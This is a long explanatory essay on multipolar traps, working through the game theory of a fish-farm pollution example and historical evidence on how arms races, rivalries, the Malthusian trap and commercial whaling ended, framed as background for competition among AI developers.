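# How multipolar traps have ended in the past, and what the record implies for competition among AI developers

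## What is a multipolar trap, and what counts as its ending?

A multipolar trap is a competition in which each party's best choice, when all of them make it, leaves them all worse off than mutual restraint would, and no party can stop competing on its own without losing out. Two countries that arm against each other can end up poorer and no safer. Fishing fleets that compete for the last of the cod can destroy the stock they all depend on. Past traps have ended through new technology, changed norms, law and agreement, the rise of a dominant power, exhaustion, and catastrophe. The race among companies and states to build advanced AI could end in any of these ways.

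The blogger Scott Alexander popularised the idea in *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). He collected fourteen examples, from arms races to scientists' bad statistical habits, and named the force behind them after Moloch, the god of child sacrifice who stands for modern civilisation in Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*. In the pattern they share, competitors can gain an edge by giving up something they value. Those who do so prosper, and the others drop out. Once everyone has given it up, their relative positions are about what they were before, but the thing they valued is gone. In *Moloch*, an entry in the AI Alignment Forum's wiki, Ruby and Ravid describe this as a bad Nash equilibrium, a situation in which nobody can do better by changing course alone. Their example is scientists who spend ever more time on grant applications because their rivals do. The total grant money stays the same, and if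 all of them promised to cap their hours, each would have a reason to break the promise.

The vocabulary has since reached AI research. An October 2025 Language Log post, *"Moloch's bargain"?*, traced the title of an AI paper to Alexander's essay.

### A lake with a thousand fish farms

Alexander's clearest case is a hypothetical one from *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, a text written about five years before it was reposted on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2017. A thousand identical fish farms, each with its own owner, share a lake. Each would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter that removes one farm's waste costs $300 a month. If every owner runs one, each earns $700 a month.

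Then an owner named Steve switches his filter off. Steve now earns $999 and everyone else $699. The others notice and copy him. By the time 400 filters are off, Steve earns $600, less than he made when everyone filtered, and the owners who still filter earn $300. Steve asks the other owners to sign a pact to filter. Everyone signs except Mike, who then earns $999 while the signatories earn $699, and they start switching their filters off again, as they did after Steve.

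Nobody in the story is stupid. Suppose that *m* of the other farms are running without filters. An owner who filters earns 700 − *m* dollars. An owner who does not filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the farm's own waste, and so earns 999 − *m*. The difference is $299 whatever the others do:

| Other farms without a filter | Earnings with a filter | Earnings without one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | $999 |
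| 400 | $300 | $599 |
| 999 | −$299 | $0 |

Defection (breaking mutual restraint for one's own advantage) "dominates" here, which in game theory means that it leaves an owner better off whatever the others choose. Each defection saves one owner $300 and costs the owners on the lake a total of $1,000. With up to 300 filters off, defectors still earn at least what they would under full restraint, so for a while they have good evidence in favour of cheating.

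This is a prisoner's dilemma with a thousand players. In the two-person original, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, each prisoner does better by confessing whatever the other does, yet both would do better if both kept silent. The entry labels the four possible payoffs with letters used below. R is the reward each player gets when both cooperate, T the temptation payoff of a player who defects alone, P the punishment when both defect, and S the "sucker" payoff of a player who cooperates alone. A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S. On the lake, T is 999, R is 700, P is 0 and S is −299.

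### When repetition sustains restraint

The fish farmers face the same choice every month, so each can use this month's move to reward or punish what the others did before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this is true of repeated games in general. In a single round only the ranking of the payoffs matters, but over many rounds their sizes matter too.

Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight an owner gives to a dollar next month compared with a dollar now. Impatience lowers it, and so does doubt that the business will still exist next month. Suppose all the owners follow a simple rule: run the filter as long as everyone has always run theirs, and switch it off for good after the first defection. An owner who keeps to the rule can expect R every month, which is worth

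R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

An owner who cheats gets T once and P in every month after that, which is worth

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Restraint pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

For the lake, that threshold is 299/999, or about 0.30. An owner who values next month's dollar at 30 cents or more does better by leaving the filter on. Almost any solvent business would value it that highly, so in theory the lake should be clean.

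The problem is that the formula assumes the other owners notice cheating at once and punish it. If an owner can run without a filter for twelve months before anyone finds out, the owner collects $999 twelve times before the punishment starts. The condition then becomes δ¹² ≥ 0.30, so δ must be at least about 0.90. If nobody ever finds out, no δ below 1 is enough.

Punishment is the harder of the two. Under the rule above, 999 owners have to give up almost $700 a month, indefinitely, to punish one whose waste costs each of them a dollar. Mike may reasonably guess that they won't. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, a reply to Alexander, attributes the failure on the lake to the fishermen's inability to punish the owners who go without filters. A penalty that falls only on the cheat, such as a fine, is far more credible. With two players the problem mostly disappears, since retaliation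 then has only one target.

Even when δ is high enough, repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If everyone expects everyone else to pollute, polluting forever is also stable. And if all the owners know which month will be the last, nobody has anything to lose by cheating in that month. They then have nothing to lose by cheating in the month before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month, back to the present.

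### Traps that look alike and end differently

Some bad situations resemble the lake but are coordination games, in which each player wants to do what the others do. A bad custom can last in such a game even though nobody would gain by abandoning a better one once it was established. Alexander mentions hospitals whose electronic record systems cannot exchange data. A hospital that adopts a common format alone gains little, but once the others have adopted it, no hospital has a reason to go back.

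Alexander's most extreme example is an imaginary country where every citizen must spend eight hours a day giving themselves electric shocks, and must help to kill anyone who disobeys, complains or fails to enforce the rules. Everybody hates the system but obeys it. Nintil, a blog that responded to the essay, proposes a way out: someone admits at a family dinner that the rule is senseless, the relatives agree, they sound out their friends, and the rule dissolves. The first person to speak must trust their relatives not to enforce the ban on complaining. Still, talk could in principle be enough, because no one wants to go on with the shocks once the others have stopped. Talk failed on the lake, even though Steve spoke to everybody and almost everybody agreed.

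A security dilemma arises when the steps one party takes to protect itself make another party less safe, and the other responds in kind. Both parties prefer mutual restraint even to being the only one armed, but each arms because it fears being the only one unarmed. Suppose a state rates mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, mutual arming at 2, and being unarmed against an armed rival at 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 4*p* and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better only when *p* is more than two thirds. Two governments that are each 60 per cent sure the other will hold back will therefore both arm.

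| Game | What each player likes best | Why the bad outcome lasts | What can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defecting while the others hold back | Cheating pays whatever the others do | Penalties, different payoffs, or repeated dealings in which others see and punish cheating |
| Coordination game | Everyone adopting the better custom | Each expects the rest to keep the old one | A believable sign that the rest will switch |
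| Security dilemma | Restraint on all sides | Each fears that the other is arming | Evidence of what the other has and intends |

Real rivalries are hard to sort this way, and the people in them often disagree about which game they are playing. Alexander treats arms races as prisoner's dilemmas. Nintil objects that the United States leaves Canada and Mexico alone, though neither could stop its army, because most people no longer want wars of conquest. If this is right, some arms races are security dilemmas, and inspectors would do more good than sanctions. Mistaking either kind of rivalry for the other can do harm, because a rival who wants to win can use reassurance to get ahead, and a frightened rival will see threats as confirming its fear.

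One or two of Alexander's fourteen examples, such as cancer, fit none of these games. As Nintil points out, a cell does not weigh incentives and decide to defect.

### What an ending can change

If a trap lasts because of how it rewards the players, it can end only when something in that structure changes. Five things could change, and the lake example is simple enough to quantify most of them.

The most direct way to end the trap is to change the payoffs. If a filter cost less than $1 a month, it would add more to its owner's own catch than it cost, and everyone would fit one without a pact. At the filter's original price, a fine of more than $299 a month for running without one would have the same effect. New technology mainly lowers costs, while norms work more like the fine, with shame or lost business as the penalty.

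A small change in the number of players can end the trap. An owner of many farms suffers more of the damage from each of them, and one with more than 300 farms would fit filters voluntarily, since each filter would save that owner more than the $300 it costs. If three companies split the lake evenly, the trap would disappear, but if four did, with 250 farms each, all four would still pollute.

Players can also become better able to see what the others are doing. Verification, which is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, shortens the time a player can cheat before punishment begins. On the lake, cutting that time from twelve months to one lowers the required δ from 0.90 to 0.30. Players may also change how long they expect to keep dealing with each other, which matters because a competitor who believes that one last round will settle everything has no reason to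 protect a reputation.

Finally, an enforcer can end the trap. Alexander's solution for the lake is for Steve to declare himself "King of the Lake" and threaten force against anyone without a filter. Full filtering is worth $700,000 a month to the farms combined, so they could pay him most of that and still come out ahead. A hegemon, a party strong enough to impose rules on the others or to bear the cost of enforcing them, can play the same role among states. These figures don't account for how the king might use his power afterwards.

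Some traps end without any restraint. Competitors run out of the means to keep competing, or a catastrophe can destroy what they were competing for. The FAQ cites the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada, where fishermen heard the warnings and worried about them, but kept fishing because a boat that held back would only have left more for its competitors. The competition ended because there were hardly any fish left.

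### Lasting ends, pauses and displacement

"Ending" can therefore mean several things, and a historical case may look like a success or a failure depending on which meaning is used.

A trap has ended for good when one of those five conditions has changed so that the parties would no longer choose to defect, even if they were free to. The filter that costs less than a dollar fully meets this definition. A king who stays on the throne nearly meets it, but that ending lasts only while he reigns.

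In a pause, the competition stops but the reasons for it remain. The Filter Pact was a pause. A race that halts because the racers are short of money is also a pause if they mean to resume when they have more. A pause can last for decades and be valuable, since people may use the time to make a more durable change. It is hard to tell a pause from a lasting end while it is still going on, because people appear to behave well in both. The useful test is to ask what a party would do if it could break the rules tomorrow, undetected and at no extra expense.

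Displacement is the outcome in which competition stops in one form and continues in another. Suppose the king inspects every filter, and the owners respond by crowding more fish into each pen and putting medicines in the shared water. The filter rule has worked, but the lake may be in no better condition. Naval powers did something similar between the world wars when they limited battleships and built cruisers instead. We can count such an agreement as a success only after looking at the whole rivalry, including whatever the agreement left out.

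### Why traps do not always reach the bottom

Alexander offers four restraints to explain why, if traps are so common, most people live well above subsistence. The first is excess resources. When a dead whale sinks to the ocean floor, the first animals to find it have plenty to eat, until others arrive and multiply and the carcass is gone. The second is physical limits. Slaves who get no food or sleep do less work, so even an owner who cares nothing for them has a reason to provide some. The third is that competition often rewards those who please people, since companies need customers and workers, and politicians need votes. The fourth is coordination, by which Alexander means agreements with some way of enforcing them, whether by police or by students who shun a classmate for cheating.

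Alexander expects the first three to weaken. A coffee plantation only has to please its customers about things they know of, so it will use a toxic pesticide that nobody has noticed yet, and with robot pickers it would no longer have to please workers. New technology keeps creating opportunities like these. That leaves coordination, but the people in the institutions that provide it compete for jobs and votes themselves. Alexander ends by hoping for a single superintelligent machine that shares human values and could permanently suppress all competition.

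Nintil thinks this is far too gloomy, and suggests that Alexander's picture would be much less gloomy if he assumed people were 95 per cent selfish instead of 100. In the lake example, though, 5 per cent altruism is not enough. An owner who counted each dollar a neighbour lost as a personal loss of five cents would value a filter at about $51 a month, which is the $1 it saves the owner's own farm plus 5 per cent of the $999 it saves the others. The filter costs $300, so the owner would have to count a neighbour's dollar at about 30 cents before fitting one voluntarily. The 5 per cent altruist would fit a $50 filter, so a little altruism can be enough once technology has made filters cheaper.

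Even in principle, unselfishness would not always prevent a trap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the dilemma does not depend on self-interest, because people who rationally pursue their goals individually, whatever those goals are, may all achieve less than if they had not done so. For example, two governments that care only about their own citizens' safety can be trapped as badly as two greedy ones.

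Mowshowitz objects more broadly in *Perfect Competition* that real competition must be imperfect, because perfect competition would destroy everything except the one quality that competitors are selected for, and plenty of other value survives. *Moloch and multi-level selection*, which summarises these rebuttals, adds that no strategy stays the best for long in an uncertain and changing world. This is a good reason to doubt that every rivalry destroys all other value. It is a weaker objection to Alexander's forecast, which accepts that value has survived so far but predicts that the conditions protecting it will pass. It also doesn't help anyone already caught in a particular trap.

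Nintil's best argument is a practical one, that the fish farmers could sign a court-enforced contract that binds nobody until everybody has signed. Mike could then no longer hold out and enjoy clean water at the others' expense, because without his signature there is no contract and everyone earns nothing. Anyone who cheated after signing would face fines. The scheme would work on the lake, though Nintil acknowledges that a stubborn owner could demand payment for signing. Since each of the others gains $700 from the deal, such an owner could in theory claim nearly all of the $700,000, and two owners who tried this could wreck the deal.

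The contract also needs a court to enforce it. Nintil doesn't see this as a problem, and distinguishes government, which is large and unchallengeable, from governance, which can be small, specialised and private, as it is where fishing communities police their own waters. Such governance differs from rule by Alexander's king, but both solutions depend on someone who can punish cheats. Rival states have no court above them that can impose a fine, so unless they can inspect each other and punish violations themselves, any agreement they sign is closer to Steve's pact than to Nintil's contract.

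## How have past arms races ended, and how often in war?

Of the 12 arms races on the best-known historical list that had finished by 1987, five ended in war between the racers, three ended in arms control, and four petered out. Scholars have counted no other kind of multipolar trap as carefully, so these figures are the closest available to a base rate for how such traps end. But they come from very few cases and depend on debatable decisions about when each race began and ended.

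The list of arms races comes from the political scientist Samuel Huntington's *Arms Races* (1958), which defines an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions that grows out of conflicting purposes or mutual fears. The definition covers rivals who want to win as well as rivals who are only afraid. It excludes states that arm for reasons of their own, so the list leaves out the expansion of the United States Navy in the 1880s and 1890s.

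Huntington wrote that an arms race can end in war, in a formal or informal agreement, or in victory for one state, which gets the balance of forces it wants and holds it until the other gives up. The Federation of American Scientists, which atomic scientists founded in 1945, reprinted his essay in 1987 with a table that sorted the 13 races into these groups, which the essay had not done explicitly. The Federation credited the judgments to Charles Fairbanks of Johns Hopkins University and others. The lengths below are based on Huntington's dates.

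| Rivals | Forces | Years | Length | Competition in | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France and Britain | Naval | 1840–1866 | 26 | Quality | Petered out |
| France and Germany | Land | 1874–1894 | 20 | Numbers | Petered out |
| Britain against France and Russia | Naval | 1884–1904 | 20 | Numbers | Petered out |
| Argentina and Chile | Naval | 1890–1902 | 12 | Both | Arms control |
| Britain and Germany | Naval | 1898–1912 | 14 | Both | Petered out |
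| France and Germany | Land | 1911–1914 | 3 | Numbers | War |
| Britain and United States | Naval | 1916–1930 | 14 | Both | Arms control |
| Japan and United States | Naval | 1916–1922 | 6 | Both | Arms control |
| France and Germany | Land | 1934–1939 | 5 | Numbers | War |
| Soviet Union and Germany | Land | 1934–1941 | 7 | Numbers | War |
| Germany and Britain | Air | 1934–1939 | 5 | Both | War |
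| United States and Japan | Naval | 1934–1941 | 7 | Numbers | War |
| Soviet Union and United States | Nuclear | 1946– | 40 by 1987 | Mainly quality | Still running in 1987 |

The reprint's summary says five races petered out, but its table shows four. With five, the total would come to 13, although the nuclear race was still on. The table also lists two of the races that ended in war as two years shorter than they were. On the correct dates, the races that ended in war lasted 5.4 years on average, those that ended in arms control 10.7, and those that petered out 20, so the summary's round figures of 5, 10 and 20 years still hold.

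Five of the 12 races, or 42 per cent, ended in war. Adding the race between the United States and the Soviet Union, which ended with the Soviet collapse in 1991 and no direct war between them, lowers the figure to 38 per cent. Even if the original 12 races were independent, a sample this small would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 72 per cent. They were not independent, because four of the five wars were parts of the Second World War and the fifth was part of the First. Five of the races had ended by 1913, all without war.

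The label "petered out" also covers different outcomes. Britain won three of the four races with that label, all of them naval, when its challengers stopped trying to change the ratio of ships. The fourth, between the French and German armies, slackened in the mid-1890s as tensions eased, and neither side won.

In three of the seven arms races that ended peacefully, the same rivals were at war within 20 years. France and Germany went to war 20 years after their first land race petered out, and Britain and Germany went to war two years after their naval race did. Japan and the United States went to war 19 years after the Washington Naval Treaty stopped their first race.

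Huntington points out that Germany took up its naval race with Britain once its land race with France had slackened, and went back to building up its army when the naval race slackened. The list counts these as three races, two of which ended peacefully, but they might also be seen as one long race that ended in war in 1914.

### Why a race might grow safer with age

Huntington argued that an arms race is most dangerous near its start. One state, the challenger, begins to arm, usually to reach parity or superiority. The challenged state may look for allies or build up its own forces at once, and either response keeps peace possible. It may also attack while it is still ahead. Huntington thought this partly explained why Japan attacked the United States in 1941, when an American shipbuilding programme was about to end Japan's naval superiority in the western Pacific.

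Another danger arises if the challenged state does nothing until the challenger has caught up, and then rearms in a panic, as Britain and France did in the 1930s. The challenger can see that the advantage it has just gained won't last, so it has a reason to fight soon. If the rivals get through this period without war, each year's increase in arms becomes routine. They may then settle the quarrel that started the race, or one of them may gradually accept second place.

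The list fits Huntington's idea well. All five wars came within seven years of the start of a race, and none of the six races that lasted longer ended in war. But Huntington developed the idea from these same cases, so they aren't an independent test of it. Four of the five races that ended in war began in 1934, and their average length mostly reflects how long the Second World War took to reach the countries involved.

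The results also depend on how the races are dated. If the Anglo-German naval race continued until the two countries went to war in 1914, it lasted 16 years and counts as ending in war, and the average length of such races rises from 5.4 years to about seven. If the first two Franco-German land races were a single race, it lasted 40 years and ended in war.

Huntington also claims that races in numbers are more dangerous than races in quality. In a race in numbers, each side adds more of the soldiers or weapons it already has. This takes a growing share of people and money from civilian life, and governments win support for it by stirring up hostility towards the rival. Eventually war may seem no worse than continuing the race.

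When states compete to build better weapons, new weapons replace old ones, so total spending need not rise. British naval spending fell from £12.8 million in 1859 to less than £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden warships. Innovation also lets the weaker side start again almost level. The Soviet Union exploded an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, but a hydrogen weapon only ten months after. Huntington thought this tendency towards equality made war less likely.

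A race in quality is also harder to finish, since every new weapon starts another round, and it could go on for as long as there was something new to invent. According to Huntington, a race in numbers is more likely to reach a definite end, whether in war, agreement or victory.

By the reprint's coding, four of the six races purely in numbers ended in war, compared with one of the six that involved some competition in quality. If the type of race made no difference, a split at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in eight. The reprint's editors also suggested that the expectation of war might lead to a race in numbers, rather than the race leading to war. A government that expects to fight soon needs more of the weapons it already has, while one that expects years of peace can wait for better ones, so a race in numbers may be a sign that a government is already planning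 a war.

### Do build-ups turn disputes into wars?

A list of arms races leaves out wars that began without one. Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of the statistical study of war, found that historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929. To learn whether arms races make war more likely, researchers had to compare disputes that followed an arms build-up with disputes that did not.

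Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, studied 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with 3 of the other 71. To identify arms races, Wallace fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending, estimated how fast it was rising before the dispute, and multiplied the two countries' rates. A high product counted as an arms race. Wallace concluded that arms races were at least an early warning of war and might well help to cause it.

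Critics soon found reasons to distrust these figures. Weede (1980) and Diehl (1983) both replied in articles also titled *Arms Races and Escalation*. One objection, which Weede helped to raise, was that Wallace had divided wars among many states into separate pairs of states. Each world war then supplied many cases in which an arms race had apparently led to war, although the pairs were hardly independent and some of the states had joined a war already under way.

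The index also multiplied the two countries' rates of spending growth, so very different pairs could get the same result. Two countries whose spending grows by 10 per cent a year get a product of 100, but so do two whose spending grows by 40 per cent and 2.5 per cent, which is closer to a one-sided build-up than a race.

Diehl, using different coding and a different index, could not reproduce Wallace's result. Three of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars (25 per cent), compared with 10 of the other 74 (about 14 per cent). A gap that large would arise by chance roughly three times in ten. Separating the two centuries and allowing for one-sided build-ups did not change the result.

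In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, Sample (1997) tried the critics' own measures of arms races on several sets of disputes. The link with war was positive and statistically significant every time, and it hardly changed when Sample removed the disputed pairs of countries from the world wars. In many of the supposedly harmless races in Wallace's and Diehl's data, the two countries were at war within five years.

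Newer data on confrontations between strategic rivals show a similar result. A confrontation counts as a war in those data if it killed at least 1,000 people. The measure of arms build-ups is still provisional.

| Data | Disputes after a build-up that became wars | Other disputes that became wars |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) |
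| Sample, using Diehl's index | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |
| Newer data on strategic rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) |

Wallace's 82 per cent is the outlier. In the other three results, the risk that a dispute after a build-up would lead to war is between 20 and 25 per cent, roughly two to three times the risk without a build-up. A long race may include several disputes. If three disputes each carried an independent 25 per cent chance of war, the chance of at least one leading to war would be 58 per cent. The results are therefore compatible with Huntington's list, in which about two in five races ended in war. Arms races do not explain most wars, since 180 of the 200 wars in the newest data had no mutual build-up before them.

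All of these comparisons begin with a dispute, so they would miss any build-up that frightened both sides into avoiding disputes altogether. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, avoided this problem by first identifying arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 and then looking for disputes. Races made both disputes and wars more likely, and there was no sign that they deterred anyone. Benmelech and Monteiro, who studied military spending more generally, did find some deterrence, but even sharp increases in spending had only a small effect.

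It is still unclear whether arms races themselves make war more likely. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, called for tests that could distinguish a direct link from an indirect or spurious one. Two states that want the same province, for example, have a reason both to arm and to fight, and might have fought even without an arms race. In that case, an arms treaty would remove a warning sign of war but not its cause. Gibler and colleagues tried to account for such hostility with a statistical model that treated the start of a dispute and its growth into war as separate steps. The link remained, but they could account for hostility only as far as they could measure it.

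It is hard to infer governments' motives from their military budgets. Two countries can increase spending at the same time for unrelated reasons, so researchers have used a rivalry between them as evidence that they were reacting to each other. Nioutsikos, who describes the debate as apparently stuck, proposes using the figures only to find periods of mutual build-up, then studying each period closely for evidence of what the governments intended.

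### How the underlying rivalries end

An arms race can stop while the rivalry behind it continues, as happened between France and Germany after 1894, so statistics on rivalries are more relevant to lasting endings. In *War and Peace in International Rivalry*, Diehl and Goertz identify 1,166 rivalries since 1816 and classify only 63 of them, about one in 18, as enduring. These are long, repeated confrontations that are hard to end, such as those between India and Pakistan or the United States and the Soviet Union.

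Diehl and Goertz borrow the idea of punctuated equilibrium from evolutionary biology to explain these cases. An enduring rivalry settles into a stable pattern that lasts until something large disturbs it. In an earlier article, Goertz and Diehl (1995) compared the dates on which enduring rivalries began and ended with the dates of political shocks, such as world wars, civil wars, transfers of territory, shifts in the balance of power and the independence of new states. They concluded that a shock was a "modest necessary condition" for a rivalry to end. Rivalries seldom ended without one, but a shock did not guarantee an ending. World wars, civil wars and national independence had the strongest effects.

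This finding is discouraging for anyone who hopes to end a rivalry by negotiation, since nobody can plan a shock and few would want to. But it is less certain than it sounds, because a world war affects so many rivalries at once that some were bound to end near one by coincidence, and the same kinds of shock also start rivalries.

Bennett, in *Integrating and testing models of rivalry duration* (1998), tested shocks alongside the other explanations on 63 enduring rivalries. The most likely causes of a rivalry's end were domestic politics and how much the disputed issue mattered to the two sides. The results for shocks and security threats depended on how Bennett measured them, and some causes seemed to work differently before and after the Second World War.

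Bennett's model also allowed a rivalry's chance of ending to change with its age. For a rivalry that has lasted *t* years, the chance that it ends soon is proportional to *t* raised to the power *p* − 1. If *p* is 1, age makes no difference. If *p* is greater than 1, old rivalries are more likely to end than young ones, and Bennett found this pattern strongly. This is encouraging in roughly the same way as Huntington's claim about long arms races, although a rivalry can include several wars before it ends.

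*Understanding Rivalry*, a book on how rivalries end, argues that domestic politics also matters. It assumes that political leaders want to stay in power, so a settlement that would benefit both countries can fail because one leader would lose office over it. This helps explain why only some attempts to end a rivalry succeed.

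## Can a new technology end a competitive trap?

An invention can end a competitive trap, and a few have done so without anyone signing an agreement. It can make the thing people compete for plentiful, make their means of competing useless, or make restraint so cheap that nobody objects to it, as a one-cent filter would on the fish farmers' lake. But inventions have also restarted contests that seemed to be over. Petroleum helped both to end the competition in whaling and to restart it.

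### The escape from the Malthusian trap

For most of history, better farming made ordinary people richer only briefly. More children survived, and the population grew until each person had about as much as before. The English clergyman Thomas Malthus described this process in 1798, and Alexander counts it among multipolar traps. A couple could gain from having another child, who would work for the family and support them in old age, but everybody shared the extra pressure on the land.

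Let *A* stand for technology, *X* for land and *L* for the number of people. In a simplified form of the model behind the economist Oded Galor's *Unified Growth Theory* (2011), output per person is

y = (AX / L)^α,

where α, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much land matters to production. If the amount of land is fixed, then

growth of y = α × (growth of A − growth of L).

Income per person stays flat when population grows as fast as technology improves. Technology that improves by 0.05 per cent a year takes about 1,400 years to double, while a population growing by 1 per cent a year doubles in 70. Before industrialization, population could easily grow as fast as technology improved.

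The economic historian Gregory Clark tested this against the wages of English building workers from 1209 to 2004, and found that before 1800 there was no upward trend in what those wages could buy. The big gains came after the Black Death, which killed at least a third of the population in the 1340s. Survivors had more land each and earned more, until the population recovered and wages fell back.

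Industry broke the pattern when productivity began to grow faster than the population. Britain's population doubled between 1801 and 1851 without the fall in wages that Malthus's theory predicted. No single machine caused the change, and Clark's comparison of wages with population suggests that it began around 1640, long before steam power.

Higher productivity alone might not have been enough to end the trap. Some countries' populations grew by 3 per cent a year in the twentieth century, which is faster than technology improves in most rich economies, so population growth could in principle have used up the gains from industry too. Falling birth rates prevented this. English women had about five children each in the 1870s and about two by the 1930s. In Galor's explanation, faster technical change made education more valuable, so parents chose to have fewer children and spend more on each.

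Clark's data fit this explanation badly. English people began to acquire more schooling when the extra pay for skilled work had not risen and families were still getting larger. The fall in French births is also hard to explain this way, since it began in the late eighteenth century, before France industrialised and about a hundred years before English births began to fall. A large Princeton study of Europe found that the decline often spread among regions that shared a language or culture, even when their economies differed. Most of the couples involved relied on withdrawal or abstinence, neither of which was new.

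The fall in births was therefore partly a social change, and that change makes this ending look permanent. Parents in rich countries are free to have six children and could feed them, but few want to.

### Did kerosene save the whales?

Nineteenth-century whalers hunted mainly for oil, which people burned in lamps and used to grease machines. Nobody owned the whales, so a captain who spared one only left it for another ship. According to a popular story, kerosene ended this competition by giving people a cheaper way to light their homes.

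American sales figures partly support it. *In Pursuit of Leviathan*, a history of American whaling by Davis, Gallman and Gleiter, argues that technology and markets brought the industry down, not a shortage of whales. Its chapter *Product Markets* (1997) estimates that whale products made up 69 per cent by value of the lighting and lubricating materials sold in the United States in 1850, 18 per cent in 1860 and 0.4 per cent in 1890.

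Most of that fall came before petroleum could have had much effect, since Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania only in 1859. Coal gas caused much of the early decline. In 1846 the United States cut its duty from $1.75 to 40 cents a ton on the British coal best suited to making gas. Gas companies stopped buying whale oil to turn into gas, and city customers then gave up their oil lamps. Lard oil took more of the market, as did camphene, a bright-burning but sometimes explosive turpentine fuel. Even kerosene was first made from coal, by people who had been looking for a lubricant.

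Petroleum then flooded the market. A whaling voyage of three or four years brought home at most 4,000 barrels of oil, while one Pennsylvania well pumped 3,000 in a day.

Others think the whalers were running out of whales. *Whale blubber and horse manure*, an essay on an economist's website, points out that oil production fell about a decade before the fleet was largest, and that the Civil War kept many Northern whalers in port. The prices and quantities that Davis and colleagues collected suggest that each side is right about a different period. Between the early 1840s and the early 1850s, American output of sperm oil, the best grade, fell by 43 per cent while its real price rose by 45 per cent. A shortage of whales would produce that pattern, especially when demand was growing. By the late 1890s output had fallen by another 85 per cent, but the price had more than halved because buyers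 had switched to other products.

The whales that survived were still unowned, and the largest had been safe mainly because nobody could catch them. Blue, fin and sei whales were too fast for rowing boats and sank when they died. *Modern Whaling* (1997), another chapter of Davis, Gallman and Gleiter's book, describes a blue whale that was hit by three harpoons, then towed three boats and a 340-ton steamer for fourteen hours before it broke free.

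The Norwegian Svend Foyn solved the problem in 1868. He fitted the bow of a small steamer with a cannon that fired an explosive harpoon. He ran the harpoon's cable over the mast to springs in the hold to keep it from snapping, and used a steam winch to hold up the carcass. Such a vessel could hunt with a crew of six. Demand also recovered after chemists learned, early in the twentieth century, to turn liquid whale oil into a solid white fat by adding hydrogen, which opened the soap and margarine markets.

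When Norway banned whaling off its coasts in 1904, its whalers set up stations from Newfoundland to Korea. By the mid-1920s many were using factory ships with a ramp at the stern. Naval Gazing's *Merchant Ships Whaling* describes how a winch dragged the whole whale up the ramp and onto the deck. This let whalers work the Antarctic without a harbour nearby.

*Emptying the oceans* (Rocha, Clapham and Ivashchenko, 2014) estimates that industrial whalers killed nearly 2.9 million large whales between 1900 and 1999, about 71 per cent of them in the Southern Hemisphere. As one species declined, the fleets turned to another. Sperm whales, which kerosene had supposedly saved, accounted for 761,523 of the whales killed. Boston Magazine's *New Bedford Scientist* reports that by mid-1962 industrial whalers had killed as many sperm whales as all the hunters of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries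 combined.

Governments founded the International Whaling Commission in 1946 to regulate whaling, but at first it did little to slow the hunt. The highest known annual catch was 66,000 whales in 1961, according to a campaign group's *2013 International Whaling Commission fact sheet* (2013). The Soviet Union did not report about one in three of the whales that Rocha and colleagues attribute to it (178,811 of 534,204). In 1982 the Commission voted 25 to 7 to halt commercial whaling from 1986.

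Messinger and Trembath, in *How Fossil Fuels Saved the Whales, Twice*, accept that petroleum made the second hunt possible but say that it also made the ban possible. At a lubricant makers' meeting in 1971, several chemists reported having replacements for sperm oil of similar quality and price, and the main American laws against whaling followed in 1972 and 1973. On this view, governments could ban the hunt because industry no longer needed it.

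Substitutes probably made the whaling ban easier to pass and to keep, but they arrived too late to prevent most of the killing. The United States had listed sperm whales as endangered in 1970, so lubricant makers already had a legal reason to look for replacements, and some speakers at the 1971 meeting doubted that many of these could do everything sperm oil did. The whales were also scarce by then. Overhunting had reduced commercial whaling by the 1970s, and some national fleets had stopped before the vote, according to Mongabay's *Global moratorium on whaling a defining moment turns 40* (2026). The Commission cannot enforce its own rules, and Japan, Norway and Iceland have hunted commercially since the ban.

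### Steam, iron and the French navy

From the mid-eighteenth century until the 1840s, France kept a navy about two thirds as strong as Britain's. In 1841 it suddenly raised its number of seamen almost to the British level. France could not hope to match Britain's whole sailing fleet, so it tried to make that fleet obsolete. In 1850 it launched the *Napoléon*, a 92-gun battleship driven by a screw propeller, and Britain had nothing as good for two years. Once Britain had caught up in steam, France moved on to ironclads, warships protected by iron armour.

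Huntington gives counts for each stage:

| Date | Ships counted | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1852 | Sailing ships of the line | 73 | 45 |
| 1858 | Steam ships of the line | 29 | 29 |
| 1861 | Screw battleships afloat | 53 | 35 |
| May 1861 | Ironclads built or being built | 7 | 15 |
| February 1863 | Ironclads ready for action | 4 | 4 |
| 1866 | Ironclads | 19 | 13 |

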